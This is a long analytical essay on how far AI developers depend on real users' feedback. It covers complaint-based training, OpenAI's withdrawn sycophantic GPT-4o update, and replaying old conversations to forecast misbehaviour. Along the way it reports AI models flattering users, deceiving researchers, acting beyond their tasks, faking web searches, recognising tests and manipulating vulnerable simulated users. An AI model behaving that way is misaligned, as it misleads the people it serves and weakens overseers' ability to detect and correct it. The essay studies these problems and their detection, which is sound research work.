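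Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way raised its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by OpenAI's o3. When the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint or the earlier answer, the win rate still rose to 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 points therefore didn't depend on reading what users had said, and the complaints added about 6 at most.

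That gain also depended on reward models, which filtered out bad prompts and rewrites. Without this filtering, the method gained only 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Some users contradicted themselves, asked for harmful things or wanted something most people would not. Their complaints were also about ChatGPT's original answers, which Llama later rewrote.

The same paper reports that feedback raised a model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. This is weak evidence about real users, because none took part. Jin and colleagues started with 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labeled each step as right or wrong. They turned the labels into comments from an imaginary user, such as one saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where a mistake is, even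 without the correction. But the simulated users could locate mistakes because they had the annotators' labels, while someone who needs help with a difficult problem often can't find the faulty step.

Peng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that real complaints say something about quality. They sorted users' reactions into four levels, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained a reward model on 186,000 of them. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the user's reaction *y* would be above each of the first three levels, then adds them up:

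$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well overall as conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. On a test of whether a reward model can choose the right answer when the wrong one has a more appealing style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the next best model. Peng and colleagues think this is because people complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Training another Llama model with this reward raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 49.6 to 51.6, and on the preference benchmark ArenaHard from 55.7 to 63.5.

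Some complaints pushed training in the opposite direction from what the developer wanted, because people often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels from such complaints, only about 0.3% of the final number of examples. The smaller version of their reward model scored a proper refusal above the alternative in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, but in 28.5% without it.

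### OpenAI's update of April 2025

The best-known attempt to train on users' approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose the final version, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH then did best in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

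The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. The team set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's own, milder account, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some worried about the change in tone and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose good results from its benchmarks and users over its testers' impressions and released the update.

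The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restored model, known as GG, still had some of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

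It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its published assessment, OpenAI said that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger. The company has not published a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell what the update would have been like without them.

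Users in the A/B test liked a model that many others hated. Those who complained in public may not have been typical users. They could also learn from seeing other people's conversations, since a person who hears that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see ChatGPT say the same to everyone else.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough, since HH also did well on daily return, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. OpenAI addressed the problem more directly by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promising to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Commercial pressure works against these changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT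 told staff that the safer model that had replaced GPT-4o wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

The episode suggests that people reward agreement whether or not it is deserved, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker and more uneven preference. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right.

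The gap was much larger, at 23.4 points, when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, where a person may badly need to hear that they are wrong. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. How much a developer's data favours flattery therefore depends on who gives the feedback and on the topic.

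Removing users' ratings would not remove sycophancy either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training. Preference training made them more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the study covers only three small open models with published training recipes, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a company adds a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product.

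### What the user cannot see

Flattery works partly because people can't always tell whether praise is deserved. Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examined this problem more generally in 127 simulated runs, some lasting a simulated year. In each run, a small language model attempted tasks during the day, and a simulated user reacted to its attempts. A judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those at night.

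Some runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. When the judge was given the true result, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In other runs, the judge was a second small model that was given only the user's request and reaction. Its early version scored politeness as approval, and once gave full marks when the user warmly thanked the assistant for trying and left after a failed purchase. Three of five runs with that judge collapsed after the first night of training and ended with scores between 0 and 3.

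Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true result. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were still correct. The cause is unknown, but it may have been too few lessons, since this judge accepted about two a day, compared with about 20 for the judge given the true result.

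The other runs used τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test τ-bench. Its customers can see the conversation but not the company's database. In one case, the agent failed to cancel all of a customer's upcoming flights as requested, but the customer said everything was perfect. The judge read such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Learning from thanks wasn't the only cause, because runs that used the true result also fell, to 13%. The difference is clearest on airline tasks, which both groups practised. Success on these rose from 28% to 35% with the true result but fell from 25% to 2% with customers' thanks.

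A short calculation shows when thanks are useful. Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of its tasks, and customers thank it with probability *a* after a success and *b* after a failure. The share of thanked tasks that really succeeded is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1 - p)\,b}$$

If customers can't tell success from failure, they approve of both equally often (*a* = *b*). The share of approved tasks that are real successes is then *p*, the agent's overall success rate, so the developer might as well choose training examples at random. Before any training, Kongsilp's judge found clear approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, 68% of the approved retail tasks are real successes. For airline tasks, the judge found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so at the same success rate only 5% of the approved tasks would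 be real successes. Approval was a worse guide than random choice there, probably because the right response to some airline customers is to refuse what they ask.

Kongsilp puts the rule this way: "a reaction carries no information the user did not have." Information theory has a formal version. If the result *Z* can affect the reaction *F* only through what the user knows, *K*, then

$$I(Z; F) \le I(Z; K)$$

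where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A cleverer judge can recover more of what the user knows, but nothing beyond it. Collecting more reactions helps only if some of the users know more. The rule also explains why Meta's hearts were a poor guide to facts, since people who ask a question usually don't know the answer.

Kongsilp's users were simulated, but ratings from real users of Claude follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Unlike these users, people who have come to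 believe something false don't know that anything went wrong. The evidence on regret is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified these cases partly from users' complaints, and unhappy people give lower ratings.

### When such feedback is worth using

People are the best judges of how they want an assistant to talk to them. They are also good judges of results they can check, such as whether a recipe worked or a letter expressed what they meant. Developers can get better feedback on results by waiting until the user has seen them. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things to be polite.

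For facts, medical advice and anything that happens out of the user's sight, a developer needs a program or an expert to check the answer. The developer can still use users' approval to judge the answer's style, provided that a pleasant wrong answer can't score higher than an unwelcome correct one. Meta added a small approval score to a larger one for helpfulness, which doesn't guarantee this. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter method that counts approval only if the answer is already helpful enough.

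An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' approval. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Judged by total approval alone, the models would appear to have improved. Developers therefore have to check separately how a model treats vulnerable people and users whose requests it should refuse, though some faults will still appear only after release.

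Users who react to responses may have different preferences from those who don't. Training on heart reactions made Meta's model more bubbly, but when Jin and colleagues inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly one. These results don't conflict, because the two products have different users. But a company that trained a single model on the reactions of its most expressive users could easily make it worse for most users.

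Adapting to each user avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues' model scored 8.3 points higher on personalisation when its reward reflected each user's tastes than when it used the same reward for everyone. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user before a question made 14 models agree inappropriately 7 percentage points more often.

Assistants probably depend on real users most to learn individual taste. Much of that feedback can be old, however, since Jin and colleagues used only stored conversations.

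## Which alignment problems show up only in use

Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Developers do much of their alignment work before the public sees a model, although alignment might seem to be where user feedback matters most. A program can check a proof, but not whether an assistant is honest or good for the people who rely on it. Some of the remaining work requires records of real conversations, but not users' opinions of them.

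### Training on written principles

A developer can write down how it wants a model to behave and have an AI model judge answers against the text. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as labellers' rankings did for InstructGPT. People still judged which answers were helpful, but they did not have to label which were harmful.

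OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI rewards ChatGPT in training for agreeing with it, among other things. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says they should also use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. For OpenAI, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and added advice on using earlier conversations to work out what a person wants.

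Writing a principle down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, so developers also have to test whether the training worked. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

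### A model the public never used

In September 2026, such tests stopped the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions that went beyond its tasks. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited a high level of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

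In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to start letting deception problems block a release.

The case is strong evidence that a developer can find serious alignment problems without releasing a model to the public. Some of the evidence of those problems may still have come from employees' ordinary work, because the company tests alignment while its own staff are using a model, before external release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The case also can't show how accurate the tests were, because nobody will learn how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have deceived its customers.

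### Replaying old conversations

Tests that people write in advance cover only the situations they think of. Models can also recognise many of these tests and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI has tried to avoid both problems by testing new models on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method.

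The researchers take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders check the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looks for new ones. The share of replies with a given fault is used to forecast how common that fault will be after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

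The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. These records are deployment data, but the method doesn't use ratings.

To find out whether replays look like tests, the researchers gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also checked how often GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned the process overseeing it.

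| Source of the task | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 29.06% |

The first column partly reflects obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Some real users also test ChatGPT informally or bring it their school assignments, which explains much of the 5.38%. The second column is more worrying, because a model that is reasoning about its oversight may change its behaviour. GPT-5.2 reasoned about its oversight more than 600 times as often in the reward-hacking tests as in real use, but replays almost eliminate this difference.

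Williams and colleagues then forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing forbidden sexual content or deceiving a user about its use of a tool. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

The replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. One of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of the 13. Across all types of misbehaviour with changes of that size, the replays were right 84% of the time.

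The replays were less useful for predicting exact rates. The simplest forecast is that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer to the real rate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but were no more accurate on average. They did better on faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of 11, but a developer doesn't know before release which faults those will be.

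The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which kept the model and the users' messages the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold, so improving the setup would have helped more than using newer conversations.

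Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows appeared in ChatGPT during the period. It began with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that auditing replayed conversations would have caught it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single, fairly common fault.

Rare faults are much harder to catch by replaying conversations. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million replays, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. Developers can improve their chances of finding such faults by choosing conversations that are more likely to trigger them, but this requires some idea of what could go wrong.

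Agents pose a different problem because they act on files and websites, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When an AI judge compared real and simulated runs, these additions raised the rate at which it mistook the simulated run for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI was able to build this test from its own employees' use of Codex.

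A company without a popular product can use public conversations instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. When the researchers replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would show a given fault more often in 63.9% of comparisons.

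### Effects on the person reading

Replaying an old conversation shows how a model would respond to a message, but not how the response would affect the person who sent it. Some effects take months to develop, so they wouldn't appear even in the person's next message. People may also start using the model in ways that old conversations don't include. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work.

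Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* looked for such effects in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming their belief that they are the victim of a conspiracy. It might replace their moral judgment, for instance by declaring a partner abusive and telling the user to leave. Or it might take over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message in a romance for the user to copy.

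Severe risks were rare. The most common, distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer that studied mainly its coding customers would see few of these cases.

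These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The ratings also measure the potential for harm, which doesn't always lead to harm.

Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not return to report what happened. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain.

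### What ratings miss

Users gave such risky conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and *Who's in Charge?* found the same pattern across topics. This doesn't prove that users preferred the risky replies, since each rating covered a whole conversation and users saw no alternative replies. But if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

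The researchers also tested whether a reward model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among the responses. This did not change the share of harmful answers much. The reward model was therefore less biased than users' ratings might suggest, but it gave little protection.

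An AI grader with a written description of the problem could tell the harmful answers from the others. This suggests that once a developer knew what to look for, it could train against the problem using written principles instead of user ratings. The new human agency value in OpenAI's Spec could serve this purpose, though OpenAI has not shown that it does.

Changes in ratings over time are also hard to interpret. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. A change in who gives feedback could have contributed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves the number of complaints, 50 of the remaining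 750 conversations are risky, so the share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the model has become no more harmful.

Some of the harm would not be visible in any single conversation. Someone might ask Claude to write a difficult message every week for a year. Each request could be reasonable, yet the person could gradually lose the confidence to write such messages alone. Anthropic examined conversations separately and could not follow people from one to the next. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who used the model less.

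### What can hold up a release

Tests before release can delay a model until developers fix the faults they find, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Replaying past conversations with the new model can also delay release while faults are fixed, but running the replays adds little waiting because the conversations already exist. Neither method requires the public to try the new model first.

Slow effects, such as dependence, can't be measured until people have used the model for some time. A developer could offer the model to a small group and wait. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a test phase for volunteers, which could reveal a change in tone within days but would have to last much longer to reveal dependence. A developer that doesn't want to wait has to release the model and watch for harm. Once it has found a problem, it can often write a test for it and check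 later models before release, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. Developers may therefore need real use to discover a problem, but not each time they try to fix it.

Alignment seems to depend on real use more than mathematics or coding does, but mostly on records of what happened rather than on users' opinions. Asking users gives the wrong answer when they like the fault or can't see it, as when the model flatters them or confirms a false belief.

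Developers can still use users' reactions to find possible problems. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then consider whether the model caused it. The company doesn't train the model to improve users' moods, which reduces the risk of rewarding flattery. But this search is likely to miss people who become happier as they lose touch with reality, so developers also need to examine conversations in which users seem satisfied.

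## Testing whether a gain needed users: comparisons with the users taken out

To find out whether a gain needed users, a developer could train the same model twice on the same budget, with and without users' data, and compare the results. Companies almost never publish such experiments, so outsiders have to rely on rougher comparisons. A few of these change one part of a single model's training. Others compare whole companies or different kinds of work, which leaves many more possible explanations for the result.

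### GPT-4 before and after preference training

An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one of the cleaner comparisons. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the version that had also gone through RLHF. The exams ranged from the American law school admission test to a theory test for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

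This comparison removes the entire RLHF stage, including the labellers' rankings, not just the users' data. If the scores had differed by 20 points, nobody could have told which part was responsible. A difference near zero is more informative, because it means users' data cannot have had much effect on these exams unless it helped and something else in the stage did equal harm.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average did. The RLHF version did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics. Much of this is probably chance, since the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions and the fall there equals four questions. The 28 differences have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 6.8/√28, or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average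 difference is therefore about −2.3 to +2.9 points, which rules out a large average effect but not a gain of two points.

The exams also suited the base model. OpenAI showed both versions a similar exam with worked answers before each set of questions, so the base model only had to continue the pattern. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on written answers, because the RLHF version would probably have had an advantage from its skill at following instructions, which is much of what preference training is meant to teach. Labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the same kind of training can make people strongly prefer a model's answers while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice exam.

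In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how companies made little further progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 came out in 2023. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Companies turned instead to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5 that were much better at difficult mathematics and software engineering.

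Comparing a current model before and after all its post-training would therefore show a large gain, as R1-Zero's rise on AIME did. But programs supplied the scores for much of that training, so the gain would be weak evidence about the effect of preferences, and even weaker evidence about the effect of users. A modern version of OpenAI's comparison would have to remove only the preference training. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero come fairly close to this, since only R1 was trained on preferences, and they scored within two points of each other on AIME. But the models also differed in other ways, including the examples R1 learned from before its reinforcement learning.

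### Adding a crowd's data to the same model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to taking users out while changing nothing else. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Companies with models on the site can collect many of its visitors' prompts, and the researchers wanted to know how much of an advantage this data gave them.

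The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the company Cohere. They used supervised fine-tuning and trained each copy for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples per copy. The copies differed only in how many of those examples came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and text in several languages.

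The researchers tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Share of training from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
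| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the score on the knowledge test. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain a 26-point rise. Most of the gain came from raising the share of arena data from zero to 30%, which added 19.2 points. Raising it to 70% added another 7.2. Singh and colleagues did not try to tune the mixture, and they regard the gain as a lower bound on what a company could achieve.

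Part of the gain could come from practising on questions that would turn up again. The researchers examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. If a similar share of ArenaHard's prompts had appeared in the training data, winning every one of them would have added at most 9 points. Most of the gain must then have another cause, such as learning what the site's visitors tend to ask and which kinds of answer do well there.

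It is harder to tell which part of the data helped. Each Chatbot Arena record contains a visitor's prompt, two models' answers and a vote. The three training runs varied only the total share of these records, so we can't separate the effects of each part. The prompts may have mattered most, as they seem to have for InstructGPT. If so, visitors helped mainly by supplying tasks, and their votes added little.

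The experiment also doesn't show that the gain required a crowd of users. The copy without arena data was trained on material that nobody had chosen to resemble the site's. Paying people to write several thousand prompts like those on the site might have closed some of the gap. The result is good evidence that arena data helps a model give answers that the site's users prefer, at least as an AI judge estimates their preferences.

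These people also differ somewhat from ordinary users. Many visit the site to try out models, and they lean towards puzzles, mathematics and trick questions. In one published set of 33,000 prompts, dozens were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical visitors with typical questions, rather than how well a model does sustained work that matters. The flat MMLU scores are consistent with this, but they can't prove that the gain was all persuasion, because MMLU would also miss a real improvement in writing or conversation.

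### Companies with few users and companies with many

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, did about as well on AIME as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI already had an enormous audience through ChatGPT, while DeepSeek had few users until its chatbot became popular that month. If a company needed its own users to build a good model, we would expect the companies with the largest audiences to have the best ones.

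Meta, by contrast, has a huge audience because it offers its assistant inside apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. But the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026 were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic, which has a much smaller consumer audience than Meta.

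So a company can match the best models in mathematics without many users of its own, and having a huge number of users is not enough to get there. Stronger conclusions are risky because these companies differ in many other ways. The most obvious is computing power, but it doesn't explain these two cases, since DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI despite having less of it and Meta had plenty. Talent is harder to rule out, because an excellent research team could make up for a lack of users and a poorly organised one could fail to learn from a billion conversations. Meta's experiment with hearts also suggests that reactions to casual chat may contain little that would help a model reason.

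A broader comparison of many companies would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a model's score *S* depends on the size of its developer's audience *U* and on its computing power *C*:

$$S = aU + bC$$

Suppose also that a developer with one more unit of audience has, on average, *d* more units of computing power. Someone who compares scores with audiences and ignores computing power will estimate the value of each unit of audience as *a* + *bd*. If *b* is 5 and *d* is 0.8, each unit will appear to be worth 4 points even if audiences do nothing (*a* = 0). Researchers can correct for this when they have hundreds of cases, but only a handful of companies build leading models, which is too few to separate the effects of users, computing power and talent. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because good models attract users.

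Such comparisons can be misleading, including those based on Chatbot Arena's own records. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly published parameters had received 29.7% between them. Companies whose models took part in more comparisons also tended to rank higher. This doesn't establish that users' data produces better models, because the site displayed some companies' models far more often than others' and let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

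Choosing the best of many scores raises a ranking even when no model has improved. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true value. Most of the researchers' criticism concerns rules that allow this. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but their training experiment doesn't depend on this criticism.

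### Other companies' users, at second hand

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that a model can improve without user feedback because its pretraining data included answers from OpenAI's models, and those answers could reflect some of what OpenAI's models had learned from users. For example, if ChatGPT's users had rewarded answers that set out their steps clearly, DeepSeek's base model could have learned that style without DeepSeek ever seeing a rating.

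Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model can pass on much more than style. The comparison between DeepSeek and OpenAI can therefore show only that a company doesn't need its own users to reach a certain level. To show that nobody's users were needed, researchers would have to start from a model trained only on text from before chatbots became common, and keep other models' answers out of every later stage of training.

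Users' data can also shape a model that never trains on it. Singh and colleagues point out that a company may use the mix of prompts it receives to decide how much weight to give its other data, or have a model write new examples that resemble a small sample of real ones. An outsider who looked only for conversations in the training set would miss this influence.

### Whether gradable and open-ended work improve alike

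Another approach is to compare kinds of work instead of companies. Training with verifiable rewards needs no users and has grown enormously. If AI improves as quickly at open-ended work as at work that a program can grade, either the skills carry over or developers have found good enough ways to train open-ended skills. If it improves more slowly at open-ended work, the cause could be a lack of user feedback, but it could as easily be a lack of experts, better AI judges or a new method. This comparison is therefore the weakest of the four tests of dependence on users, but it covers the work that most people care about.

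Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Its main evidence comes from its own staff's sessions with Claude Code. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the tasks in the most open-ended group, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. In June 2026, Ord disputed that the squishier capabilities improve in the same way as the others.

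Much of the disagreement depends on what "open-ended" means. Anthropic uses the term for problems with no clear specification, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but a program could have graded the result, because the jobs either crashed or ran. An essay or a research paper is open-ended in another sense, because people have to judge whether it is good.

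Anthropic's other evidence comes closer to this second kind. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few cases, this 13-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong also favored the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that judgment is improving, but they can't show that it is improving as fast as coding.

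### Tests on research papers

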